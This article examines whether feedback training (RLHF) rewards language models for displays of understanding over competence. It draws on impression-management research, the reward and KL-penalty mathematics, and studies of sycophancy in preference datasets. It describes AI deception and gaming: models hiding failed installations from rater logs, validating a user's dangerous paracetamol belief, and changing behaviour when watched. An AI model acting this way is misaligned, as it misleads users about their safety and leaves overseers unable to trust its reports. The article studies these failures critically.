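# Does feedback training teach language models to seem understanding rather than to understand?

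## What is the difference between seeming to understand and understanding?

Language models are the programs that produce text for assistants such as ChatGPT. Part of their training, called feedback training, uses people's judgements of their replies, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One worry is that people may reward a reply because it sounds attentive and knowledgeable. Training would then make replies sound this way more often, whether or not the model has the understanding that such replies normally indicate.

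A person with flu writes to an assistant late in the evening: "I'm scared, my fever won't come down. I've had eight 500 mg paracetamol tablets since this morning and I'm about to take a flu drink too. That's safe because it's a different medicine, isn't it?" A reassuring reply might be: "You've been fighting this fever all day and you're frightened, which is completely understandable. Yes, the flu drink is a different medicine, so you can safely have it as well." A plain reply might be: "No. Flu drinks often contain paracetamol, and you've had the most you should take in 24 hours. Check the packet, and ask a pharmacist what else you can take."

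The plain reply is right. The user counted products instead of the total amount of paracetamol in them. *Paracetamol for adults*, a patient guide from Britain's NHS, sets a limit of eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours. It warns against adding other medicines that contain paracetamol, such as cold and flu remedies, because too much can damage the liver.

The two replies differ in their displays of understanding, which are words that signal empathy or comprehension, whether or not anything warrants them. Only the reassuring reply contains a paraphrase and a validation. Perceived understanding is how well the person with flu thinks the assistant has grasped the situation. Competence is doing the task correctly, including getting the user's situation right, and researchers have to measure it independently of how readers react to the reply. The reassuring reply fails on competence, although it is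 accurate about the fear.

A reply can display understanding and also be competent. In the paracetamol pair, a better reply than either would acknowledge the fear and then give the warning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, has a pair of replies to someone panicking about a presentation. One is blunt and the other warm, but both recommend a practice run and some rest. Because the replies differ in warmth but hardly in advice, such pairs are more useful than the paracetamol pair for finding out what raters reward.

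Psychologists who study couples make much the same distinction. Riehm's theoretical paper *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* (2026) separates felt understanding from demonstrated understanding, which consists of statements about a person that the person's own account can confirm or refute. To measure accuracy, researchers record two partners talking. Each partner then watches the recording alone, reports their own thoughts at marked moments, and guesses the other's. Independent raters score the guesses against the reports, so the score doesn't depend on whether either partner felt understood. Feeling understood has no consistent relation to actual accuracy, according to *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication*. Similarly, in *PAIR* (2026), users' ratings of how well a conversational agent understood them showed little correspondence with the error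 in its numerical estimates.

Riehm also points out that some statements about a person are too general to be wrong. "Completely understandable" fits nearly any fear, whereas the statement that the flu drink contains paracetamol could be wrong, and a reader can check it. A conversation can continue without such a check. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Is That Clear?* that questions and acknowledgements establish enough mutual understanding for two parties to carry on, but do not guarantee that what comes next is correct.

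### A working definition of understanding

For the purpose of testing, a model understands a matter to the extent that it observably does three things: answers correctly, applies the relevant concept to new cases, and bases its response on an accurate picture of what the user needs. In the paracetamol case, the correct answer is a warning. A new case would be a user who wants to add Panadol, a common brand of paracetamol, to the same eight tablets. A model that warns about the flu drink but approves the Panadol answered the first case correctly without having learned the rule behind the warning.

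New cases matter because a good explanation is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a handful of questions will expose the mistake. A model's errors need not follow human patterns. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to produce the rhymes. Testing a model's understanding therefore requires having it use a concept as well as define it.

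To understand what a user needs, a model often has to look beyond the question. *BASIS* (2026), which tests whether models notice mistaken beliefs, includes a cook whose paste will not dissolve. The cook assumes that it needs more heat or stirring, but the paste repels water. Weaker models answered as if the cook were right, while stronger ones corrected the mistake. Even a model that can state what a person believes may fail to use that knowledge, though *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found that this gap was wide on one benchmark and small or reversed on others.

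Philosophers may object that all this measures competence rather than understanding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, hold that competence concerns behaviour, while understanding a domain requires a mental model of how its parts fit together. On this view, two students with the same exam record can differ in understanding. Others, such as Robert Brandom, equate understanding with practical mastery. The working definition can be used without settling this dispute. On Queloz and Beckmann's own account, people care about understanding because it indicates competence that holds up in unfamiliar conditions, and new cases test for that directly. Their account also explains why displays of understanding influence people. People rarely see a doctor's full track record, so they take a clear explanation as evidence of skill, which is often reasonable among humans.

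The working definition leaves open whether a language model is conscious or feels anything, since a model might pass or fail every one of these tests with or without an inner life.

### How feedback training works

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. The resulting model does little besides continue text. Lambert gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated fragments of web text.

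Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example replies, and it learns to answer. They don't score the model's own replies at this step. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT.

Then people enter as judges. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its output changed to a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

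P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two replies to one prompt, P is the probability that a judge prefers A, and r(A) and r(B) are the replies' scores. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. The formula has no term for truth, so correctness affects a reply's score only to the extent that it affects which reply annotators pick.

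The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them in place of a human rater, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in, and a model that chases its scores too hard can end up with worse replies. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They maximise the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best possible solution has an exact form:

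π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is a reply, and r(x, y) is the reply's score. π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model, normally the one that SFT produced, gives that reply, and π(y | x) is the probability that the ideally trained model gives it. The function exp is the exponential, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; for each prompt, dividing the right-hand side by a constant makes the probabilities of all replies add up to one. Lambert's derivation rearranges the objective into the divergence between π and this normalised right-hand side, plus a term that π cannot affect. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal, so the ideal π is the one the formula gives.

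Training can turn a modest majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour in the model. Suppose the starting model gives the reassuring and the plain reply equally often, and 60 of 100 annotators prefer the reassuring one. Under Bradley–Terry, the reassuring reply then has a reward about 0.4 points higher. Between these two replies, the optimal model chooses the reassuring one 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. Real training runs do not reach the optimum and real reward models fit imperfectly, so these numbers illustrate only a tendency.

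The formula also shows why the worry needs testing. If a sympathetic paraphrase adds the same amount to the score of right and wrong answers, training multiplies the frequency of both by the same factor. If annotators notice errors and mark them down, correct answers gain too. Which effect is larger depends on how the annotators judge, which the formula doesn't determine.

Current practice is more complicated than this outline. Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same objective but fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Many add reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics, and some of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes merge the skills of ten or more specialised models. A trait of the finished assistant may come from any of these stages, so researchers need to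 compare the model before and after feedback training to attribute the trait to it.

### Annotators and users

The judgements come from two different groups. Annotator feedback comes from people developers hire to compare replies; large companies employ full-time teams of them, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025). User feedback comes from people using a product, and is plentiful but lacks quality control. An annotator can in principle look up the paracetamol limit before choosing, whereas the person with flu decides whether to press thumbs-up knowing only what the reply has just told them.

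Users often give feedback by reacting to a single reply, without comparing it to an alternative. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes such a system for Meta's chatbot, where users can add a "Love" reaction to a reply. The developers trained one reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, a second on expert annotators' choices between pairs of replies, and a third to penalise harmful replies. Love reactions clustered in areas such as personal writing and bonding with the AI, and users often added them to end a conversation warmly.

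*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot in production, judged such signals unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies. One reason was that users often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying reply and saved it for the final answer. Training directly on thumbs-ups would therefore penalise an assistant for asking how many tablets someone has already taken. OpenAI, by contrast, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in a ChatGPT update of April 2025. It later thought that this may have contributed to the update's sycophancy, the habit of affirming what users believe or have done whether or not it is right.

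### Four claims to test

The worry about feedback training is really a chain of four claims, and evidence for one link is not evidence for the next.

1. Raters favour displays of understanding even when correctness is equal. The cleanest test gives them two replies with the same content, one with the paraphrase and validation and one without. An even split, or a preference for the plain version, would count against the claim. A preference for the display would not prove the raters foolish, since a frightened person may take in a warning better when it comes kindly.

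2. Feedback training increases the displays. Here the comparison is between the same model before and after feedback training, on the same prompts. The claim fails if displays do not become more frequent, or if SFT had already produced the whole increase.

3. Competence does not rise to match, or it falls. Correct answers, success in new cases and accuracy about the user's situation would all have to improve in step with approval to refute this. It would be too strong to claim that feedback training never improves skills. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, cites Tülu 3, an open model whose preference-training stage improved mathematics and coding along with chattiness, as well as a 2023 report on the Qwen models in which human ratings rose and benchmark scores fell. The answer may well depend on the recipe.

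4. People are misled as a result. One measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that human evaluators judge to be correct; another is the quality of the decisions people go on to make. If the false positive rate stays flat or falls after feedback training, and people decide at least as well with the assistant they rate higher, the claim is wrong. The person with flu might like the reassuring reply and still read the packet. The words "as a result" also need their own evidence. By its author's later account, users credited ELIZA, a 1966 program that turned their sentences into questions, with insight and concern, and nobody had trained ELIZA on feedback. Only a comparison with a model that has not had feedback training can show how much of the error the training adds.

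## Why would rewarding approval favour the appearance of understanding?

Feedback training makes a model produce more of whatever raters pick, so its effects depend on what people approve of. We can make a first guess from how people behave, since they also depend on one another's approval and shape their behaviour to get it. Sociologists and psychologists call this impression management.

### Performing for an audience

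Goffman (1959), in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, compared ordinary working life to theatre. He began by observing that much of what an audience wants to know about someone, such as their real attitude or the quality of what they are selling, does not show during the encounter. People therefore rely on signs, and give their trust or money before they can find out what they got for it. An annotator comparing two answers to a medical question is often in this position, as is the person with flu, who can press thumbs-up long before any harm from the extra paracetamol would show.

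Goffman calls the place where someone performs, and keeps up the standards of that performance, a front region. In the back region, the performer knowingly and routinely contradicts the impression given in front, behind a barrier that keeps the audience out. A motorist who leaves a car at a garage collects it in working order and never learns how many mistakes the mechanic made first. When there is no such barrier, people perform where they are. Goffman quotes a study of a wartime shipyard in which men who heard that the foreman was coming began tightening bolts that were already tight. He calls this "make-work". The foreman wanted useful work but could see only whether the men were busy, so they made sure to look busy.

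An assistant's reply is a kind of front region. It is less clear that a language model has a back region in the full sense, since that requires a performer who knows the impression is false. But a modern assistant does much of its work out of the user's sight, reading web pages and running commands before it presents the result.

Audiences can check a performance against behaviour that the performer is less likely to be controlling. Goffman gives an example from his fieldwork in Shetland, where a crofter's wife would listen to a visitor's polite praise of her cooking while watching how quickly he lifted his fork. She trusted the speed of the fork, an expression the visitor *gave off*, more than the praise he *gave*. Goffman thought that the witness would usually keep this advantage, because people are better at seeing through a performance than at managing every detail of their own. Someone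 reading a chat reply loses most of this advantage, because patience, care and hesitation all reach the reader as text, and feedback training acts on all of the text.

*Impression Management*, a review by the psychologists Leary and Kowalski (1990), later divided the performance into two processes. The first, impression motivation, is how much a person wants to control the way others see them. It rises when the impression matters to the person's goals, when those goals are valuable, and when the person's current image falls short of the one they want. For example, people flatter bosses and teachers more than friends, and they flatter a boss more when the boss has more to give. The second, impression construction, is choosing which impression to make and how to make it. That choice depends on the audience's values, the person's self-image, the identity they would like to have, the role they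 are in, and what others already think of them.

The distinction between impression motivation and impression construction is useful here because the second can occur without the first. A reward model is a detailed record of what one audience values, and reinforcement learning fits the wording of replies to that record, which is a form of impression construction.

Leary and Kowalski argue that impression management is mostly not pretence. People usually present themselves as they see themselves, because they have real qualities they like to show, they fear being caught in a claim they can't sustain, and most of them believe that lying is wrong. Some do exaggerate when they are unlikely to be caught. A reward model built from people's choices reproduces mainly one of these restraints, the risk of being caught, and only to the extent that raters catch errors.

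### Tactics and the replies they resemble

In 1982, Edward Jones and Thane Pittman sorted self-presentation into five tactics, according to the impression a person is trying to make. *Impression Management*, an online guide from Simply Psychology, lists the tactics with the risk of each and adds a sixth, behaviour matching. The replies in the table are invented and continue the flu drink example.

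| Tactic | Impression sought | A reply that resembles it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingratiation | Likeable | "You're right that it's a different medicine, and it was sensible to ask." | The flattery shows |
| Self-promotion | Competent | A confident account of how the liver handles paracetamol, accurate or not | Someone exposes the missing ability |
| Exemplification | Morally worthy | "I'd rather be honest with you than tell you what you want to hear." | Looking sanctimonious |
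| Intimidation | Dangerous to cross | "Ignore this and you'll have only yourself to blame." | Empty threats destroy credibility |
| Supplication | Helpless and deserving of help | "I'm only a language model, so please forgive me if this is wrong." | Looking lazy or manipulative |
| Behaviour matching | "One of us" | Repeating the user's own words in the same worried tone | It reads as mockery |

Ingratiation and self-promotion fit an assistant's situation best. Ingratiation is an attempt to seem warm, and self-promotion is an attempt to seem competent. In an influential account by the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues, people judge each other mainly on these two dimensions, which concern whether someone means well and whether they can act on it. A reply that does well on both will seem attentive and knowledgeable. Any reader can see whether a reply sounds friendly, but judging whether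 it is competent often takes the knowledge the reader came for. Intimidation is the least promising tactic, because an annotator can choose the other reply.

Finding a tactic in a reply does not mean the reply is only for show. According to the same guide, admitting a weakness is supplication if the aim is sympathy, and exemplification if the aim is credit for honesty. An assistant that says "I can't tell what is in your flu drink" may have neither aim and simply be telling the truth.

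People are also worse at self-presentation than the theory may suggest. Steinmetz, Sezer and Sedikides describe it as conveying qualities such as competence or warmth, and question the common assumption that most people succeed at it. People get little feedback on their attempts, since few listeners will tell a flatterer that the flattery was excessive. A model in training gets a score for every reply it writes, so it may become better at self-presentation than the people it first imitated.

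### Lectures and job interviews

The theory predicts that a good display will win approval even when there is little understanding behind it. The best-known test is a hoax reported in *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973). Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, and coached him to lecture on mathematical game theory in the training of doctors, a subject he knew nothing about. The talk was lively and funny, but full of double talk, invented words and contradictions. Eleven mental-health professionals and educators heard it live, and another 44 people watched a recording. Most of the 55 rated the lecture favourably in a questionnaire.

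The study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The audience heard no competent lecture for comparison and took no test, so the study could not show how much the performance had caused approval to diverge from learning. The subject was also outside the listeners' field, which made the nonsense hard to spot.

Ware and Williams filled some of these gaps in 1975. They recorded six versions of one lecture, combining three levels of content with either an expressive or a flat delivery, and tested the students who watched. Students who saw an expressive version gave higher ratings. They also scored better on the test, perhaps because a lively speaker holds attention better. When Abrami, Leventhal and Perry pooled such experiments in 1982, they found that expressiveness had a large effect on ratings and a small one on learning, while content affected learning more than ratings.

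Raters can sometimes distinguish enjoying something from learning from it if someone asks them to. Peer and Babad showed the Fox recording to students again in 2014, and the students enjoyed the lecture but did not believe that they had learned much from it. Feedback training often collects one overall preference, so an annotator who enjoyed one reply and learned more from another has to combine both judgments in a single choice.

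Job interviews come closer to an annotator's task, because the interviewer must choose between candidates before seeing any of them work. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, 2009) combined earlier studies of applicants' appearance, impression management, and verbal and non-verbal behaviour. These were more closely related to interviewers' ratings than to later job performance. Ratings were especially open to such influence in unstructured interviews, where interviewers choose their own questions and criteria. Asking annotators which of two replies is better, with no further guidance, is rather like an unstructured interview. Still, these are correlations, and self-presentation is a relevant skill in some jobs, such as sales.

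Unlike interviewers and lecture audiences, some annotators can look things up before they choose. The human studies therefore make it plausible that raters overvalue displays of understanding, but they don't show by how much.

### Does a model need to want to impress?

One obvious objection is that none of this applies to a language model. A model has no salary or reputation to protect, and there is no good reason to think that it minds being disliked. Jones and Pittman's definition also seems to exclude it. They define strategic self-presentation as features of behaviour "designed to elicit or shape others' attributions" (quoted in Greenwald and Breckler, 1985, *To Whom Is the Self Presented?*). One might therefore say that if nobody designs the behaviour to have that effect, it isn't impression management.

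But selection can shape an appearance without anyone designing it. Hoverflies came to look like wasps because birds avoided the stripier ones, and no hoverfly had to want to look dangerous. Feedback training works in a similar way. If raters slightly prefer replies that open by validating the user, the model will come to validate people habitually, without needing to represent a rater, let alone care about one.

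Goffman described something similar in people. He wrote that the traditions of a role can lead someone to give a well-designed impression without being consciously or unconsciously disposed to create it. Leary and Kowalski likewise describe much self-presentation as habit. For example, an employee entering the boss's office may tuck in a shirt and smile without thinking.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally defines deception by its effect on a rater's beliefs and by whether it makes the system's performance look better. Scott Emmons, a co-author, told Filan in *33*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that they deliberately left the system's mental processes out of the definition. Suppose a robot opens the fridge and its owner, for some odd reason, concludes that it has cleaned the house. Nobody would accuse the robot of scheming. But if the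 owner's mistake earns the robot a thumbs-up, training by trial and error will lead it to open the fridge again.

Selection can't establish whether a particular model also has something like a motive. This matters in practice because a model with a motive can adjust its behaviour to whoever is watching, and can stop performing when nobody is, while a habit is less flexible. Recent experiments have looked for this sensitivity to an audience.

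Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence is conscious, each between four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A notice at the start told the copies who, if anyone, was observing them. The main measure was how much the ratio of distinct words to total words rose between the first and last rounds. It rose by about 24 to 25% when the notice announced monitoring that was not automated, by 22.2% when the monitor was another AI system, and by 17.7% when university researchers were the audience but were not monitoring. The differences across all five conditions were modest (p = 0.031). Message length varied more clearly, and the copies that had an audience without monitoring wrote longer messages, averaging 1,239 characters.

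The wording of the notice changed the style of the debate, but that doesn't amount to managing an impression. Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers the ratio of distinct words to total words, so part of the difference in vocabulary may come from the difference in length. Varied vocabulary is also not a display of understanding. And we would expect a model that follows instructions to respond to a prominent notice about university researchers, whatever its training had rewarded.

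Personality questionnaires give a more direct test, because some answers make a person look better than others. *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys* (Salecha et al., 2024) tested several models on questions about traits such as extraversion and neuroticism, varying how many questions appeared in one prompt. With more questions, which make a personality test easier to recognise, the models' answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait. GPT-4's answers moved by 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, a very large shift. Rewording the questions and changing their order did not remove the effect. It looks like impression management, but the models could have learned it from human text, since people's answers to such surveys have the same bias.

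Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, followed a related trade-off through training. They used a mathematical model of polite speech in which a speaker has tasted a bad cake and must say something to the baker. The speaker picks a remark u according to its total utility:

U(u) = ω_inf · U_inf(u) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pre · U_pre(u)

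U_inf is high when the remark lets the baker work out what the speaker really thought. U_soc is high when the baker will feel good about what they infer. U_pre, the presentational utility, is high when the remark makes the speaker seem to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness. This term represents impression management, since it concerns how the speaker seems rather than what the baker learns about the cake. The three weights ω set how much each goal counts.

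In the original experiments, people who tried to be both honest and kind tended to make indirect remarks, such as telling the baker of a one-star cake that it was "not amazing". The weight on presentation was large in every condition, at 0.62 for people told to be informative, 0.54 for those told to be informative and kind, and 0.44 for those told to be kind.

Murthy and colleagues fitted the same formula to the choices that language models made. They trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on two sets of preference data with two algorithms, which gave eight combinations. The fitted weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training, but the starting model appeared to matter more for the final weights than the preference data or the algorithm did. This suggests that not every trait of an assistant comes from its annotators. However, both starting models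 were "instruct" versions that their developers had already trained on preferences, so some of the starting models' influence may have come from earlier feedback.

### Three cases with the same rewards

Whether displays of understanding grow at the expense of competence depends on how the two are related in the replies available to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct answer earns a reward of 0.5, a display of understanding earns 1.0, and a reply with both earns 1.5. These figures correspond to raters who prefer a correct reply to an otherwise identical wrong one 62% of the time, and a reply with a display to one without it 73% of the time. With a penalty strength β of 0.5, the earlier formula for the ideal trained model multiplies a reply's starting probability by e ≈ 2.72 if it is correct and by e² ≈ 7.39 if it contains a display, before rescaling.

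**Correctness and display are independent.** At the start, half of the replies are correct and 20% contain a display, with no connection between the two. After training, the share of correct replies is

(0.5 × 2.72) / (0.5 × 2.72 + 0.5) ≈ 73%

and the share with a display is

(0.2 × 7.39) / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8) ≈ 65%.

Correct replies and displays of understanding have both become more common, and users are better off because they meet fewer errors. The remaining errors look better, however, because 65% of wrong replies now contain a display, up from 20% at the start. Wrong replies have fallen from 50% to 27% of the total, but wrong replies with a display have risen from 10% to 17%. A user can't use the display to tell good replies from bad ones, because replies with a display are correct exactly as often as those without.

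**The model lacks the information to be right.** Some users might ask whether "my flu drink" contains paracetamol without naming the product. If it does in half of the cases and the model must answer yes or no, both answers earn the same average reward for correctness. This common factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so correctness stays at 50%. The reward for displays of understanding works as before and raises them from 20% to 65%. The replies therefore sound more understanding without being more accurate. The model could avoid the problem by asking for the product's name, provided that raters reward this.

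**Correctness and display are in conflict.** Now the user believes something false. The model either contradicts the user, which is correct and earns 0.5, or validates the belief, which is wrong and earns 1.0. If the two replies are equally likely at first, the correct one ends up with

2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39) ≈ 27%.

Training has nearly halved the rate of correct answers, although the raters valued correctness and the reward for it was the same as in the other cases. Validation's half-point lead means that only 62% of raters prefer it. As in the earlier example, a weaker penalty would magnify that majority, and with β = 0.1, correct answers would fall below 1%.

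The conflict arises partly from leaving out the best reply, which acknowledges the user's fear and then corrects the mistake. That reply would score 1.5, more than either of the others. If the starting model gives the kind correction, the blunt correction and the false validation equally often, training raises the kind correction from a third of replies to 67%, and correct answers rise from 67% to 76%. If the kind correction starts at only 5% and the other two split the rest equally, it rises to 17%, but the false validation still makes up 60% of replies and correct answers fall from about 53% to 40%. The same raters can therefore make a model more or less accurate, depending on how often it gives the kind correction before training.

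The calculation shows why a single average score for accuracy can mislead, although real rewards do not simply add up. The model in these examples becomes more accurate on questions where users hold no mistaken belief, and less accurate only when the user is wrong.

### When raters see only part of what happened

The three cases depend on raters liking displays of understanding. Lang and colleagues show that rewarding approval can favour appearance even when raters care only about results, if they cannot see everything that happened.

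In their mathematical set-up, an AI system acts over several steps, for example by installing software, and sees the full state of the world at each step. The rater sees only some observations, such as a log file, and uses them to form a belief about what probably happened and estimate how good it was. The rater then chooses between two runs of the system based on their estimated values, following the same logistic rule that reward models use. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if raters had judged the true value of each run, G, when they actually judged the value it appeared to have, G_obs. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF therefore recovers G_obs, up to a constant, and then trains the system to maximise G_obs on average.

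A rater can overestimate or underestimate the value of a run. The overestimation error is G_obs − G if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs if that is positive, and zero otherwise. For a policy π, the rule by which the system chooses its actions, let E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) be the average overestimation and underestimation errors, J(π) the average true value, and J_obs(π) the average apparent value. The trained policy can fail in two ways compared with the truly best policy.

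- In *deceptive inflation*, E⁺ is higher than under the best policy and so is J_obs. The system looks better because the rater overestimates it more.
- In *overjustification*, E⁻ is lower than under the best policy and so is J. The system corrects the rater's doubts, but at a cost to the work itself.

Emmons explained deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan using the example of a childhood chore. A boy who is told to clean the house but wants to play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or he can keep taking a detour through the living room with his broom so that his parents see him working, which is overjustification. His parents are right to believe he is working, but the cleaning takes longer and he blocks the television.

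The theorem states that if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not among those that look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It assumes that the same state always produces the same observation. The reason takes only a few lines. By the definitions, for any policy,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

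The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. Since this difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, the trained policy must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. If E⁺ is higher, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If E⁻ is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its J is also lower.

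The argument is sound but quite limited. It describes what must happen when what looks best differs from what is best, but gives no estimate of how often they differ. However, one assumption favours RLHF, because the raters in the theorem choose according to a tidy formula, and Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad with real people. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same choices.

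Two small examples show how the type of failure depends on the rater's expectations. In the first, the system installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package of programming tools. It can attempt the second installation normally or in a way that discards any error messages. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the system hid a failed attempt or never made one. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely rates such a log too highly, and the system learns to hide its errors, much as mistakes in Goffman's garage are kept out of the customer's sight.

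In the second example, the system installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves nothing in the log, but the system can also switch on long, detailed logging, which the rater dislikes reading. If the rater is too suspicious of an empty log, the system learns to produce the detailed one, and the rater has to read proof of work that was fine anyway. If the rater is too trusting, the system may learn to skip the installation, since an empty log earns credit whether or not NumPy was installed.

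Lang and colleagues checked both examples in simulation. In the first, the behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted, and in the second it did so with four exceptions. The rater was a formula and the systems were small decision problems, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but are not evidence about how annotators judge a language model's replies.

If raters knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, J_obs would equal J, and training for appearance would be the same as training for results. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Raters' beliefs are also hard to keep accurate because the system changes in response to their judgements. Filan pointed out that a rater who expects deception 80% of the time will get a system that over-explains itself, while one who expects it 1% of the time will get a system that deceives, so neither expectation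 comes true. Emmons noted that even a perfect reasoner has no evidence of what a robot does in a room without a camera.

Overjustification is the milder failure, and some people would choose it. Filan rather liked the idea of a robot that makes an effort to keep its owner informed. Emmons called it a tax on caution, but also a force against deception, because a system that gains from looking good has a reason to reveal what it has done well. Similarly, when an assistant shows its working at length, the facts may fully support the understanding it displays, but reading the explanation can still take up the user's time.

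Applying the theorem to ordinary conversation takes a further step, because the person with flu can read the whole reassuring reply but can't tell whether it is true. Emmons told Filan that he did have such cases in mind, and that a fact the AI system can work out and the rater can't is in some sense one the rater can't observe. But he added that the paper proves nothing precise about raters with limited reasoning. The paper also assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world, which excludes systems that tell the rater how things went. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures them that the money is growing when it is not. The theorem therefore does not yet cover statements like "You can safely have it as well".

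## What do human raters reward?

Lang and colleagues' theorem does not establish how often ordinary raters approve of a reply for the wrong reasons. The most direct evidence is the raters' choices, before any model has trained on them. Researchers have re-examined HH-RLHF several times. It is a public collection from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues criticise Anthropic for mostly letting the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant.

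### Agreement and truth

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 of these comparisons and had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features. For instance, GPT-4 judged which reply was more truthful, which was more empathetic, and which agreed better with the beliefs the user had stated or implied. They then fitted a regression to the crowdworkers' choices:

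P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature than reply B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the difference in scores written as a weighted sum of named features. Because the formula includes all the features at once, each weight estimates how much one feature affects raters' preference when the two replies are equal on the others.

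The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in a set held back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so the 23 features seem to capture most of what a reward model can learn from these comparisons. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of a win, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chances. None of these effects was large, since a single feature changed the probability of winning by at most about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

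There are two problems with reading this as a preference for sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which replies were truthful, so when it missed an error, a rater who missed it too would have seemed to be rewarding truth. Users are also often right, so a reply that agrees with them is often correct.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, dealt with the second difficulty by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid. The model also rated each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. The researchers used it to grade HH-RLHF and two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between two models' replies. For Community Alignment, annotators in five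 countries chose among four replies at a time.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Some of that advantage was justified, because when the user had made a valid factual claim, raters who preferred agreement were usually choosing the right answer. In those cases, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

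The difference is troubling when the user is wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, the largest that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report for any such category. It was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred to see the user challenged. Higher stakes did not reliably make people more careful. As the user's claim became more consequential, the overall difference rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

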